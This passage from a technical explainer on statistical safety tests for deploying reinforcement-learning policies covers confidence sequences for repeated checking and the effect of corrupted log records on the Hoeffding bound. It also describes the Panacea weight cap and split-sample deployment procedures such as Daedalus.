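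| Data | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| 2 million trajectories from the behaviour policy | 0.077 |
| 5 million trajectories from the behaviour policy | 0.0803 |
| The same 5 million plus 1 million from the evaluation policy | 0.081 |

The paper prints the last bound as 0.81, evidently a misprint, since the policy's true value is 0.086.

The first bound showed an improvement so small that it might not justify the cost of switching, so Thomas and colleagues collected 3 million more trajectories, increasing the total from 2 million to 5 million. The distance between the bound and the true value fell from 0.009 to 0.0057, or 0.63 times its earlier size. This matches the square-root rate, which predicts a ratio of √(2/5) ≈ 0.63.

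They then deployed the new policy in the simulator, collected a million trajectories from it and computed the bound again. The result supported keeping the policy, but the new data could have supported a higher bound. Their procedure uses one threshold for all records, so a trajectory from the evaluation policy counts no more than any other. If clicks at different steps are close to independent, an empirical Bernstein bound on the last million trajectories alone would be about 0.085. Including the 5 million older trajectories, whose weights vary more, lowered the bound to 0.081.

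Thomas and colleagues decided to collect more data because of the first bound, and they used the full delta of 0.05 for each of the three bounds. Each bound would be valid if it were the only one planned, but together they guarantee only that the chance of at least one error is at most 15%.

### Why a second look breaks the guarantee

Suppose a company computes a bound from 2,000 records, finds that it falls just short of the required level, and collects another 2,000 records to try again. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses a case like this to show where ordinary confidence intervals fail. The final sample size depends on the data, because the company would have stopped if the first bound had been high enough.

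The effect favours bad policies. If a policy's true value is just below the required level, some logs will make it look good enough at the first look that the company deploys it without seeing the data that would have corrected the error. If the policy isn't approved at the first look, the same error can still occur at the second. If the bound has an error rate of exactly 5% at each look and the second look doubles the data, the chance of a wrong approval is about 8%, calculated with the normal distribution. More looks raise it further.

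The Hoeffding bound often has an actual error rate far below delta, so checking it a few extra times as data is added may do little harm in practice. But the guarantee does not cover these repeated checks, and the problem is more serious for tight bounds such as the t-test. If an analyst kept checking forever, a t-test bound would be certain to exceed the true value at some point, because the penalty shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and the largest fluctuations of the average shrink slightly more slowly.

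When the number of looks is fixed beforehand, the simple remedy is to divide delta among them. With K looks at delta/K each, the chance of an error in any of them is at most delta. For the Hoeffding bound, this replaces ln(1/delta) with ln(K/delta). At delta = 0.05, ten looks raise the logarithm from 3.00 to 5.30 and the penalty by 33%.

In the worked example with 2,000 records, the penalty becomes 0.182 and the lower bound 0.438, so the policy narrowly fails. If there is a look after every 250 records and the average stays at 0.62, the policy first passes at the tenth look, with 2,500 records. The digital-marketing study would have needed three looks. Dividing delta among them would probably have put the first bound slightly below the behaviour policy's 0.0765, but the second would still have been above it.

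### Confidence sequences

Dividing delta works poorly if the company wants to look after every record or doesn't know how long it will collect data. A *confidence sequence* is a series of bounds L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on with a single guarantee that covers all of them:

Pr(L_n ≤ V for every n) ≥ 1 − delta

An ordinary bound has a low error rate for each n separately, whereas a confidence sequence is built so that, with probability at least 1 − delta, no bound in the series is ever too high. The company can then check the bound at any time, stop for any reason, and resume later. It can also keep the highest bound seen so far, even if the latest one is lower.

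Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, built such sequences for off-policy evaluation in one-step problems and knew of no earlier ones. Their method extends the betting argument described earlier by letting the gambler change the stake from one record to the next. The simplest version uses only the weighted returns and works as follows:

1. Choose a candidate value v and give an imaginary gambler one unit of money.
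2. Before looking at record i, choose a stake λ_i that is at least 0 and less than 1/v. The choice may depend on earlier records but not on record i.
3. Multiply the gambler's wealth by 1 + λ_i(X_i − v).
4. Rule out v if the wealth ever reaches 1/delta.
5. Do this for every v between 0 and 1. The lower bound is the smallest value not yet ruled out.

Each bet is still fair if v is the true value, even though the stakes now vary. The wealth cannot become negative, because X_i is at least 0 and λ_i is below 1/v.

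Markov's inequality limits the probability that the wealth is at least 1/delta at one particular time. Ville's inequality, published in 1939, extends this to all times at once. If the gambler stops betting as soon as the wealth reaches 1/delta, the expected wealth after any number of records is still one unit, because nobody can make a fair game profitable by choosing when to stop. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the gambler reaches 1/delta within that number of records is therefore at most delta. Since this is true for any number of records, it is also true for an unlimited number. The procedure therefore rules out the true value V with probability at most delta, and the lower bound cannot exceed V unless V has been ruled out.

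In the two-action problem, with V = 0.45 and delta = 0.05, suppose the gambler bets against v = 0.30, the behaviour policy's value, with a constant stake of 0.37. A record of action A has a weighted return of 2 and multiplies the wealth by 1.63. A record of action B has a weighted return of 0.0625 and multiplies it by 0.91. After 125 records, 25 of them showing action A, the wealth is just over 1/delta = 20, so the analyst rules out 0.30. With the Hoeffding bound, the analyst needs around 270 records to rule out the same value and can check only once.

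If the gambler bets against the true value of 0.45 instead, the two factors are 1.57 and 0.86. Their average, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, is exactly 1, so the gambler has no advantage.

### Choosing the stakes

A stake of 0.37 is close to the best constant stake in this problem, but the analyst would need to know the true probabilities to find it. In practice, the stakes have to come from earlier records. Waudby-Smith and colleagues suggest

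λ_i = √(2 ln(1/delta) / (s² × i × ln(1 + i)))

where s² is an estimate of the variance from the records before i. They cap the stake at a fixed fraction of 1/v, somewhere between a quarter and three quarters, so that a single record cannot wipe out the gambler. A poor rule makes the bound looser but never invalid, as long as it uses only past records.

When the bound is computed only once, at a fixed n, they replace i × ln(1 + i) with n. In their simulations, the resulting bounds were much tighter than the truncation bound of Thomas and colleagues, though they say they did not aim to prove their method better.

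Karampatziakis and colleagues also let the gambler bet on the importance weights. The expected weight is 1, so when a log's average weight is above 1, the estimated average return is probably too high as well, and the gambler can exploit this with a second stake. They tested both versions on 1,000 simulated sequences of 100,000 records. The two-stake version's error rate approached the permitted 5%, while the one-stake version's stayed lower, so its bounds were more cautious than necessary.

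The tighter version is valid in fewer cases because it needs a known limit on the weights and an expected weight of exactly 1. If the behaviour policy never takes some of the evaluation policy's actions, the expected weight is below 1, and a gambler who bets on low weights can win even against the true value. The one-stake version and the Hoeffding bound both stay valid in that case.

### Why the largest weight need not be known

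The one-stake procedure does not use b. The Hoeffding bound needs b because an unusually large weighted return could push the average far above V. In the one-stake procedure, a large return multiplies the wealth by a large factor, but Ville's inequality still holds because the game is fair on average. The proof requires only that losses are limited, which follows from weighted returns never being negative.

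Waudby-Smith and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a clinical trial. Most patients receive a new treatment with probability 1/5, but a small high-risk group receives it with probability 1/1,000. An analyst evaluating a policy that always gives the new treatment must weight most treated patients by 5 and a few by 1,000. A Hoeffding penalty based on the largest weight would be 200 times as large as one based on a weight of 5, even if the log contains nobody from the high-risk group. The betting bound instead depends on how much the observed weighted returns vary, and its stakes are set without using the figure of 1,000.

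Predictions of the return can reduce the variance further, as in doubly robust estimation, but the corrected values can then be far below zero, and the gambler could lose everything. Waudby-Smith and colleagues prevent this by truncating the predictions so that no corrected value falls below −k, for a k the analyst chooses. Stakes must then stay below 1/(v + k). A larger k makes better use of the predictions, which tightens the bounds in large logs, but it also lowers the limit on stakes, which loosens the bounds in small logs.

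These papers study one-step problems. The one-stake argument also works if X_i is the weighted return of a whole trajectory, but the variance still makes long episodes hard to evaluate.

### What continuous monitoring costs

A bound that allows unlimited looks must shrink slightly more slowly than 1/√n. The best possible rate is √(ln ln n / n). The double logarithm arises because the company can space out its looks. If it looks only each time the logged data doubles, the number of looks grows like ln n, and dividing delta among them puts the logarithm of that number, ln ln n, into the penalty. Bounds that reach this rate use a refinement of this idea called stitching, which also covers the times between doublings.

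Waudby-Smith and colleagues give a formula that achieves the rate. Let W be the sum of the squared differences between each X_i and the average of the records before it, with that average capped at 1 and W never below 1. Without predictions, their lower bound is

L_n = average − (√(2.13ℓW + 1.76ℓ²) + 1.33ℓ²)/n

where ℓ = 2 ln(ln W + 1) + ln(1.65/delta). A negative result counts as zero. The double logarithm grows so slowly that quadrupling the data still cuts the main term by 49%, instead of 50%.

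The table compares the penalties in the worked example with 2,000 records, an average of 0.62 and delta = 0.05. The row for looks after every record uses a schedule from *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) that gives the nth look a share of delta proportional to 1/n². The row for doublings applies the same schedule to looks at 125, 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 records.

| Method | Looks allowed | Penalty | Lower bound |
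|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | One | 0.137 | 0.483 |
| Hoeffding, delta divided equally | Ten | 0.182 | 0.438 |
| Hoeffding, delta divided by schedule | At each doubling | 0.205 | 0.415 |
| Hoeffding, delta divided by schedule | After every record | 0.342 | 0.278 |
| Formula of Waudby-Smith and colleagues, variance 1.2 | After every record | 0.141 | 0.479 |

Because the variance is low, the last method allows unlimited looks for almost the same penalty as a single Hoeffding bound. It also does not need b. Its penalty is about 60% larger than the empirical Bernstein penalty of 0.088 for a single look at the same data.

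The method with the best rate is not always the tightest. In the simulations of Waudby-Smith and colleagues, another of their sequences was much tighter, even though it shrinks at the slower rate of √(ln n / n). Chugg and Ramdas (2025) introduce a formula with the same slower rate in *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices*. For averages that may change over time, it gave the tightest explicit bounds they had found, up to about a million observations. The formula requires values between 0 and 1, so an analyst would first have to divide the weighted returns by a known b.

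### Monitoring a candidate policy

Karampatziakis and colleagues propose using confidence sequences for "gated deployment". The company keeps running the old policy and collecting data. After each record, the analyst updates a confidence sequence for the new policy's value minus the old policy's value. The company switches to the new policy if the lower bound rises above zero, and discards the new policy if the upper bound falls below zero.

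A test of the off-policy sequence used a handwritten digit recognition task, where the reward is 1 for the correct label and 0 otherwise. The new policy was better by about 0.17, and the old policy's random choices kept every weight at or below 100. At delta = 0.01, the off-policy sequence needed 657 records to establish that the new policy was better. An ordinary trial that ran both policies side by side needed 440, with 220 for each.

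The trial was faster because its rewards had no importance weights and so varied less. But if the new policy had been worse, 220 users would have experienced it before the company found out, while the off-policy sequence would have exposed no one. That would be a strong reason for a clinic to use the off-policy sequence, although the result comes from an easy problem with a large difference between the policies. By the square-root rate, either method would need roughly a hundred times as many records to detect a difference of 0.017.

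*Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (Molitor, 2026) extends the method to a choice among several policies, dividing delta among them. The analyst drops a policy once its upper bound falls below another policy's lower bound, and stops when only one is left. The number of records needed is roughly proportional to 1/gap², where the gap is the difference in value between the best two policies. Molitor found in simulations that stopping early can save substantial data compared with fixing the sample size in advance. The method is meant for analysts who cannot control how the data is collected, such as a research team working with another team's experiment.

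Asiaee applies confidence sequences to claims about which internal parts of a neural network produce a behaviour. Researchers test such claims by changing the network's internal state many times and measuring the effect, and they often check the results as they go. In one test, 13 components of the language model GPT-2 Small accounted for 97.2% of the behaviour on average. A betting sequence needed 102 measurements to show that the true figure was at least 90%, whereas a Hoeffding sequence needed 1,875. Across the experiments, betting needed 10 to 30 times fewer measurements.

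Much of that gain comes from comparing betting with a weak baseline. The Hoeffding sequence divides delta among all possible looks, using the schedule that gave 0.342 in the table. A one-sided Hoeffding bound with a single planned look would have needed only about 290 measurements for the same claim. Betting was still almost three times as efficient, and it let the researcher stop at any time.

The betting sequences above require the policy's value to stay the same, but the longer a company collects data, the more likely the environment is to change. Waudby-Smith and colleagues simulated a sudden change after 1,000 records, and the betting bounds failed to contain the true average. Their formula with W stays valid when the value changes, but it bounds the average value over the whole period. If a policy was worth 0.60 for the first 1,000 records and 0.40 for the next 1,000, a lower bound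 of 0.48 is correct for the average of 0.50, even though the policy is now worth less than the required 0.45.

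## How far corrupted records can raise the bound

The guarantee behind the lower bound assumes that every record shows what the behaviour policy did and what followed. It does not cover sensor failures, doctors' notes that name the wrong drug, or tampering with a database. A few false records can be enough for a bad policy to pass the safety test.

*Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Ozisik and Thomas, 2020) works out how much harm false records can do. Seldonian algorithms must meet a user's safety requirement with probability at least 1 − delta, and often use a safety test to do so. Chittepu and colleagues count it as a strength that these algorithms work without knowing the data's distribution. However, the records must still come from that distribution, and false records don't. Ozisik and Thomas had in mind cases such as sepsis treatment in intensive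 care, where researchers had trained a policy on data taken from doctors' handwritten notes.

### The security measure

Suppose a log holds n genuine records and k false ones. Ozisik and Thomas let the false records take whatever values do the most harm. A test that withstands this worst case also withstands milder errors, including the accidental ones that make up most real errors. Ozisik and Thomas consider only errors that raise the bound for a policy that is worse than the behaviour policy, because those errors put a bad policy into use.

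Their measure, *alpha-security*, is the largest rise in the lower bound that k added false records can cause. A smaller α means a more robust test. Formally, a test is secure with constant α if, after the user raises the required level by α, a bad policy passes with probability below delta, whatever the k records contain.

If false records can raise the bound by at most α, then the corrupted bound can exceed the original level plus α only if the clean bound already exceeded the original level. For a bad policy, that happens with probability at most delta, the error probability the user accepted.

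### Deriving the largest rise

Since no return exceeds 1, the range b equals the largest possible importance weight. A false record raises the bound most when it has that weight and a return of 1, which makes its weighted return b.

Let A be the average weighted return of the n genuine records. With k worst-case records added, the Hoeffding bound becomes

(nA + kb)/(n + k) − b × √(ln(1/delta)/(2(n + k)))

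Subtracting the clean bound from the corrupted one gives the rise:

b × [√(ln(1/delta)/(2n)) − √(ln(1/delta)/(2(n + k)))] + (b − A) × k/(n + k)

The rise is largest when A is zero:

α = b × [√(ln(1/delta)/(2n)) − √(ln(1/delta)/(2(n + k))) + k/(n + k)]

The difference between the square roots is the amount by which the penalty falls because the formula counts false records as sound data. The fraction k/(n + k) comes from the shift in the average. *Concentration Inequalities in the Wild* (Ozisik, 2021) gives the full algebra and proves that the bound never falls when an added record's weight or return increases.

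Setting A to zero overstates the rise for most real logs. Ozisik and Thomas accept this because finding the exact worst case would require knowing which logs the behaviour policy can produce.

The table shows the parts of the formula for 1,500 genuine records and delta = 0.05, as multiples of b.

| False records (k) | Fall in the penalty | Shift in the average | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 |
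| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.0066 | 0.0067 |
| 49 | 0.0005 | 0.0316 | 0.0321 |
| 150 | 0.0015 | 0.0909 | 0.0924 |

In every row, nearly all of the increase in the bound comes from the average, and the shrinking penalty accounts for less than 2%. Forty-nine false records can raise the bound by 0.16 when b = 5 and by 32 when b = 1,000, although the policy's true value cannot exceed 1.

If a fault overwrites genuine records instead of adding new ones, the log stays the same size, so the penalty doesn't change. Overwriting k of the n records can raise the average by at most bk/n. For 49 records out of 1,500, that is 0.0327b, almost the same as for added records.

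An analyst who can put an upper limit on k can use the formula directly. In the worked example, 2,000 records with b = 5 gave a bound of 0.483, and the required level was 0.45. If up to 13 of those records may be false, α is just under 0.033 and the policy still passes at the raised level, but it fails if 14 may be false.

### Why 49 false records can be enough

When b is very large, the number of false records that breaks the test hardly depends on the policy. The following calculation is separate from the paper but agrees with its experiments. The corrupted bound equals

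A × n/(n + k) + b × [k/(n + k) − √(ln(1/delta)/(2(n + k)))]

If b is in the thousands or more, the second part decides the result. It is negative while the false records' share of the log is smaller than the square root, and positive afterwards. The change of sign comes when

k > √((n + k) × ln(1/delta)/2)

With n = 1,500 and delta = 0.05, the right side is 48.15 for k = 48 and 48.17 for k = 49. The 49th corrupted record therefore turns a very negative bound into a positive one. Once b exceeds about 1,500, that record raises the bound above 0.8 even if the genuine records contribute nothing.

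| Genuine records | False records that turn the bound positive | Share of the log |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 29 | 5.5% |
| 1,500 | 49 | 3.2% |
| 10,000 | 124 | 1.2% |
| 100,000 | 388 | 0.4% |

More genuine data doesn't make the test safe against a fixed error rate, because the penalty shrinks as the log grows, while a 2% share of false records shifts the average by the same amount in a log of any size. That share is below the threshold in the table with 500 records but well above it with 10,000.

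Lowering delta helps little. For 1,500 genuine records, the threshold rises from 49 false records at delta = 0.05 to 60 at 0.01 and 74 at 0.001.

When b is small, more corrupted records are needed to raise the bound to a given level. Suppose the candidate in the worked example is worth only 0.40, so that a typical bound from 2,000 genuine records is 0.263. Lifting that bound to the required 0.45 would take 84 worst-case records. The large penalty happens to give some protection here, because a method with a smaller penalty would start closer to the required level.

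### The grid-world and diabetes experiments

Ozisik and Thomas tested two problems, each with an evaluation policy that was worse than the behaviour policy. The first is a grid world, in which an agent crosses a three-by-three board from one corner to the opposite corner and earns more the sooner it arrives. The second uses a type 1 diabetes simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. An insulin pump uses two settings to calculate the dose before each meal, and a policy is a probability distribution over those settings. The return is higher when blood glucose stays near its best level. Each record is one draw of the settings and its outcome, so the problem has one step.

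They estimated each policy's true value by running it 10,000 times. They then generated logs of 1,500 records, added worst-case records, and averaged the resulting Hoeffding bound over 750 trials.

| Problem | Behaviour policy | Evaluation policy | False records needed, ordinary importance sampling | False records needed, weighted importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 0.797 | 0.728 | 49 | 1 |
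| Diabetes | 0.218 | 0.145 | 49 | 1 |

The last two columns give the number of false records at which the average bound reached the behaviour policy's value. The inferior policy passed in about 0% of trials with fewer false records and about 100% with more. For ordinary importance sampling, the 49 false records make up 3.2% of the enlarged log. Ozisik and Thomas compare that to one morning of data from a wrongly configured insulin pump.

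### Why ordinary importance sampling is not the safer choice

Ozisik and Thomas reject the idea that 49 against 1 favors ordinary importance sampling. With 1,500 clean records, the ordinary method subtracts a penalty of 0.0316b. When b is huge, the bound starts far below zero, and the false records first have to make up that distance. A test with a bound that low rejects good policies as well as bad ones. In one of the two problems, the scale for the plotted bounds runs to the order of 10²⁹, although the quantity being bounded lies between 0 and 1.

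The weighted estimate, which divides by the sum of the weights, starts much closer to the truth. The experiments used a range of 1, so its penalty was only about 0.03. In the diabetes problem, the bound without corrupted records would be near 0.11, and the required level is 0.218. If the 1,500 genuine weights average 1, one false record with a weight of about 210 and a return of 1 is enough to close that gap. In the grid world, the weight would have to be about 880.

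The security measure points the other way. For weighted importance sampling, Ozisik and Thomas derive

α = Δ + k × w_max/(w_min + k × w_max)

where Δ is the fall in the penalty, and w_max and w_min are the largest and smallest possible weights. The fraction never exceeds 1, so α is at most slightly above 1, whereas the ordinary method's α grows in proportion to b. Ozisik and Thomas don't conclude from this that the weighted method is more robust either. How easily a test breaks also depends on the gap between the two policies' values and on how accurate the clean bound is. An α of 1 is little comfort when the returns themselves lie between 0 and 1.

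The Hoeffding penalty is not valid for the weighted estimate even on clean data, so Ozisik and Thomas use a weaker definition for that estimate, *quasi-alpha-security*. It requires only that corrupted data pass at the raised level no more often than clean data pass at the original level.

### Panacea

Since the largest rise is proportional to b, a smaller range limits the damage. Ozisik and Thomas propose an algorithm called Panacea, which works as follows for ordinary importance sampling:

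1. State the largest number of false records the log might contain, k, and the largest rise in the bound to tolerate, α.
2. Compute the cap

   c = α / [√(ln(1/delta)/(2n)) − √(ln(1/delta)/(2(n + k))) + k/(n + k)]

3. Replace every importance weight above c with c.
4. Compute the Hoeffding bound with c in place of b.

The cap is found by solving the formula for α for the range. Panacea can be used without knowing which records are false, and the worst case stays the same even if the attacker knows about the cap. Truncation, described earlier, also limits large values, but the analyst picks its threshold to get the tightest bound, not to resist false records.

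The table gives the results for ordinary importance sampling. The cap was recomputed for each k, using the true number of false records. The second column shows the cap for k = 49.

| Tolerated rise (α) | Cap at k = 49 | False records needed, diabetes | False records needed, grid world |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | None | 49 | 49 |
| 5 | 156 | 49 | 50 |
| 1 | 31 | 53 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 59 | 68 |
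| 0.1 | 3.1 | Not reached by 150 | Not reached by 150 |

The formula fits these figures well. If the genuine records in the diabetes problem average 0.145 after capping, it predicts 49, 53 and 58 for the three largest settings of α. Panacea therefore helps little until α is small.

The experiments compared the capped bound with the behaviour policy's value, not with that value plus α, so a bad policy could still pass with Panacea in place. The theorem's guarantee applies only to a test that uses the higher level. A good policy has a chance of passing that test only if α is smaller than the improvement the team hopes to prove. In the grid world, an α of 0.5 would raise the required level from 0.797 to 1.297, which is above the true value of any policy.

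### What the cap costs

As with truncation, a low cap can greatly reduce the estimate for a good policy. Suppose the policy in the worked example always chooses the same one of the five actions and earns 0.62 on average. A fifth of the records then have a weight of 5, and the rest have a weight of 0. An analyst who allows for 20 false records and tolerates a rise of 0.02 in the bound must cap the weights at about 2. Even if every record is genuine, the cap reduces the average from 0.62 to 0.25 and the bound from 0.483 to about 0.19, so the policy fails by a wide margin.

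With 1,500 genuine records, k = 1 and α = 0.1, the cap c is 148, which makes the penalty 4.7, too large for any policy to pass. The analyst can instead use a lower cap chosen from separate records, since any cap below c also keeps the rise in the bound within α.

The version for weighted importance sampling has a more serious problem. Its cap is

c = w_min × (α − Δ) / (k × (1 − α + Δ))

Whenever α − Δ is below k/(k + 1), c is smaller than the smallest possible weight. Every weight in the log then becomes c, and the estimate becomes the plain average of the logged returns, which measures the behaviour policy's performance. The threshold k/(k + 1) is 0.5 for one false record and 0.98 for 49.

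This appears to explain why Panacea with the weighted method needed 65 false records to fail in the diabetes problem at both α = 0.01 and α = 0.5. A plain average of returns around 0.218 would reach the required level after about 62 false returns of 1 were added. In the grid world, the same calculation gives about 250, and the bound never reached the required level in the tested range. The weighted version thus resists false records at these settings because it ignores the policy it should evaluate. At α = 1, the cap is much looser, and one false record was again enough to cause failure in the diabetes problem.

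### Limiting the number of false records

Panacea's guarantee holds only if k is at least the true number of false records. In the published NeurIPS (2020) reviews, one reviewer doubted that users could always supply a realistic or tight limit on that number. Ozisik and Thomas suggest basing k on known error rates of the software that processes the data.

Other work on corrupted data has a similar requirement. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows a fraction ε of the records to contain arbitrary rewards and next states, but assumes that the logged states and actions are correct. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also states its results in terms of a corrupted fraction ε.

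An audit can supply the limit k on the number of false records. In the worked example, the policy passes if at most 13 of the 2,000 records are false. Suppose the clinic compares 400 randomly chosen records with the original documents and finds no errors. If 14 or more records were false, the chance of finding no errors would be below 5%. The clinic can then use k = 13, but because the audit may have missed errors, the total probability of a wrong approval can now be as high as 10% instead of 5%. The audit also assumes that the original documents are accurate.

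The worst case can be much worse than a realistic fault. In the worked example, 13 false records that each have a weight of 1 and a return of 1 raise the average by about 0.0025, while 13 worst-case records raise it by 0.028. But the formula assumes that no weighted return exceeds b. If a clerk enters a probability of 0.20 as 0.02, a weight of 5 becomes 50, and the damage can exceed α. Any weighted return above b must be an error, so the analyst should look for such records before computing anything else.

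False records within the range are harder to find. Ozisik and Thomas point out that rare events matter in these problems and can look like fabrications. Specialists may recognise records that are medically or physically impossible. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer asked for a reminder that a mathematical guarantee does not replace these specialist safeguards. The published paper says the diabetes treatment would still need medical oversight.

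In *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020) propose a way to direct specialists to the records that most affect the estimate. They remove one record at a time, measure the relative change in the estimate, and show specialists every record whose effect exceeds a set threshold. If a record looks wrong, the analyst can drop it and recompute the estimate, restrict the claim to cases that do not depend on it, or declare the evaluation unreliable. The researchers tried the method on a cancer simulator and, with practising clinicians, on intensive-care records of patients with dangerously low blood pressure. For importance sampling, the check applies to whole trajectories, and large weights strongly affect which ones it flags.

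This check works well when one record dominates, as in the weighted experiments, but is weaker when a fault affects many records. With 49 worst-case records and a huge b, each supplies only about 2% of the ordinary average, so a 5% threshold would flag none of them. If two false records dominate a weighted estimate, removing either one barely changes the estimate because the other remains. Removing all records from one device, ward or day together can reveal such a group.

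Dropping a suspect record because its weighted return is large lowers the Hoeffding bound, so doing this by mistake makes the bound more conservative. An analyst who drops records because their returns look too low raises the bound, and needs evidence from outside the returns, such as a device's fault log, to justify it.

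## Using the bound to decide whether to deploy a policy

A clinic that trusts its log can use the safety test to decide whether to deploy a new policy. The test must use records that were not used to choose the policy, so a clinic with only one log has to split it into one part for choosing and one for testing.

### The procedure

1. Set the required level and delta before looking at any returns.

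2. Split the log at random into a training set and a test set. Thomas and colleagues put one fifth of the trajectories in the training set and four fifths in the test set. All records from the same patient should go into the same set.

3. Use the training set to choose a single candidate policy.

4. Compute the candidate's lower bound from the test set, once.

5. Deploy the candidate if the bound reaches the required level. Otherwise keep the old policy.

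In the worked example, the split leaves 1,600 of the 2,000 records for the test, which raises the Hoeffding penalty from 0.137 to 0.153. A candidate with an average weighted return of 0.62 then gets a bound of 0.467 and still passes the threshold of 0.45.

The guarantee still holds after the search for a candidate because the test set is independent of the training set. Whichever candidate the search selects, its lower bound on the test set exceeds the candidate's true value with probability at most delta. This holds for every possible training set, so it also holds on average over all of them.

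The required level is often an estimate too. Thomas and colleagues set it to an estimate of the old policy's performance in their experiments. If that estimate is too low, a candidate can pass and still be worse than the old policy. When the old policy collected the whole log, the analyst can avoid this problem by bounding the improvement directly. To do this, the analyst replaces each X_i with (w_i − 1) × G_i, whose expected value is the new policy's value minus the old policy's. With weights between 0 and 5, these terms lie between −1 and 4, so the range is still 5 and the penalty stays the same. The candidate passes if the lower bound on the improvement is above zero.

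### Testing several candidates on the same data

Suppose a team skips the split, tests two bad policies on the whole log at delta = 0.05, and deploys either one if it passes. The team makes a mistake if either bound is too high. Thomas and colleagues point out that the chance of this can be as large as 2 × delta, or 10%. The chance is 10% if the two bounds are never too high in the same log, 9.75% if the errors are independent, and close to 5% if the two policies are nearly identical. An automated search compares far more than two policies. With 100 bad policies and independent errors at 5% each, the chance that at least one passes is over 99%.

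The main alternative to splitting is a union bound, which divides delta among the M policies just as it would among repeated looks. The Hoeffding penalty then contains ln(M/delta), which makes it 59% larger than for a single policy when M = 100 and delta = 0.05. The table compares the two approaches in the worked example.

| Candidates (M) | Penalty with a union bound, 2,000 records | Penalty after a split, 1,600 records |
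|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.152 | 0.153 |
| 3 | 0.160 | 0.153 |
| 10 | 0.182 | 0.153 |
| 100 | 0.218 | 0.153 |
| 9.8 million | 0.345 | 0.153 |

In the last row, M is the number of ways to assign one of five treatments to each of ten groups of patients. The penalty is only two and a half times the penalty for a single policy, because it depends on M through a logarithm.

With three or more candidates, the split gives the smaller penalty, but the team then has only 400 records for choosing a candidate. With a variance of 1.2, an average over 400 weighted returns has a standard error of 0.055, so the team can easily choose a candidate that is not the best. A union bound uses all the records for every policy and lets the team deploy any policy that passes. However, the team must list the policies before seeing the data, which it can't do when searching over continuous settings.

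A team can also combine the two approaches by using the training set to pick three candidates and then testing each on the test set at delta/3, which gives a penalty of 0.179.

### Choosing a candidate that is likely to pass

Any learning algorithm can propose the candidate, but one that only maximizes estimated return tends to choose policies with huge importance weights, which then fail the test. Thomas and colleagues use the training set to predict the lower bound each policy would get from the test set. A policy's score is its weighted importance sampling estimate if the predicted bound reaches the required level, and the predicted bound otherwise. The search returns the policy with the highest score.

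With a small training set, this search overfits and finds a policy that does very well on those few records but fails on the test set. To counter this, the algorithm searches only among mixtures of the old policy and a new one. With a mixing share of 0.5, an action that the old policy takes with probability 0.4 can have a probability between 0.2 and 0.7 in the mixture. The algorithm selects the mixing share by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on most of the training set and scores the result on the rest.

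Mixing also limits the range b. If the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, a mixing share of 0.1 caps the per-step ratio at 1.1, which keeps b small even in 20-step episodes. However, a mixture this close to the old policy can improve on it only a little.

### The policy-improvement experiments

Thomas and colleagues tested the procedure on a four-by-four gridworld with at most 10 steps, on mountain car, and on a digital-marketing simulator built from a large company's data. They used delta = 0.05 and compared three lower bounds: truncation with empirical Bernstein, the t-test and the BCa bootstrap. In mountain car, they ran the one-time procedure 100 times at each of four log sizes.

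| Trajectories | Result in mountain car |
|---|---|
| 50 | The truncation bound never approved a new policy |
| 200 | The t-test and bootstrap versions reached an average return of about 0.6 |
| 900 | The truncation bound approved better policies |
| 5,000 | All three versions found an optimal policy |

The bootstrap needed the least data and the truncation bound the most. Cross-validation reduced the number of trajectories the truncation version needed to find an improvement from 900 to 400. Conservative policy iteration, an earlier algorithm proven to improve the policy with each change, was much slower. In the gridworld, it would have needed more than the 1,400 trajectories shown in the results to make a single change.

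No bad policy passed in the gridworld or the marketing simulator. In mountain car, every version had an error rate below 0.6%, far less than the permitted 5%. The evidence for marketing is weaker because it comes from only ten runs. Even if each run had a one in five chance of containing an error, all ten would be free of errors about 11% of the time. The low error rates also depend partly on the candidates, since a test can make an error only by passing a bad one. In problems with a mediocre starting policy, the search mostly proposes good candidates.

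### Repeating the procedure

A company that has deployed a better policy can use it to collect data and look for a further improvement. Daedalus, an incremental algorithm by Thomas and colleagues, keeps a list of approved policies, which at first contains only the old one. In each round, it runs the approved policy with the highest estimated return for a fixed number of trajectories, adds one fifth of them to the training set and the rest to the test set, and tests a new candidate. When a candidate passes and looks better than every policy on the list, Daedalus adds it and empties the test set.

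Emptying the test set wastes data, so the experiments used a variant, Daedalus2, that keeps it. If the algorithm approves a policy based on the first test set, that policy collects the next training set, which the algorithm uses to choose the next candidate. It then tests this candidate partly on the first test set. Because the old test records influenced the choice of candidate, their weighted returns may be biased.

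Thomas and colleagues argue that this indirect influence is small compared with the benefit of a growing test set. The low error rates above, which include those of Daedalus2, are consistent with that view. But the argument is not a proof, and the exact guarantee covers Daedalus2 only until the first change of policy, because until then the old policy collects all the data regardless of the test results.

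The incremental version makes better use of a given number of trajectories because each improved policy collects data that is more informative about even better policies. With 200 trajectories in mountain car, the t-test and bootstrap versions reached an average return between 0.7 and 0.86, compared with about 0.6 when they processed the whole log at once. The bootstrap version found improvements with as few as 50 trajectories.

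Error probabilities also add up over repeated rounds. Each round has an error probability of at most delta, and the paper gives min(1, 2 × delta) as the limit for k rounds. This appears to be a misprint, because a union bound gives min(1, k × delta). If every candidate is bad and each round tests a new one on fresh data with an error rate of exactly 5%, the chance of at least one error in ten rounds is 40%, which exceeds the 10% limit from the printed formula. The mountain-car runs added 50 trajectories per round up to 900, so their overall limit over 18 rounds is 18 × 5%, or 90%. A company that wants delta to cover the whole sequence must divide it among the rounds, as it would for repeated looks at one policy.

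### Seldonian algorithms

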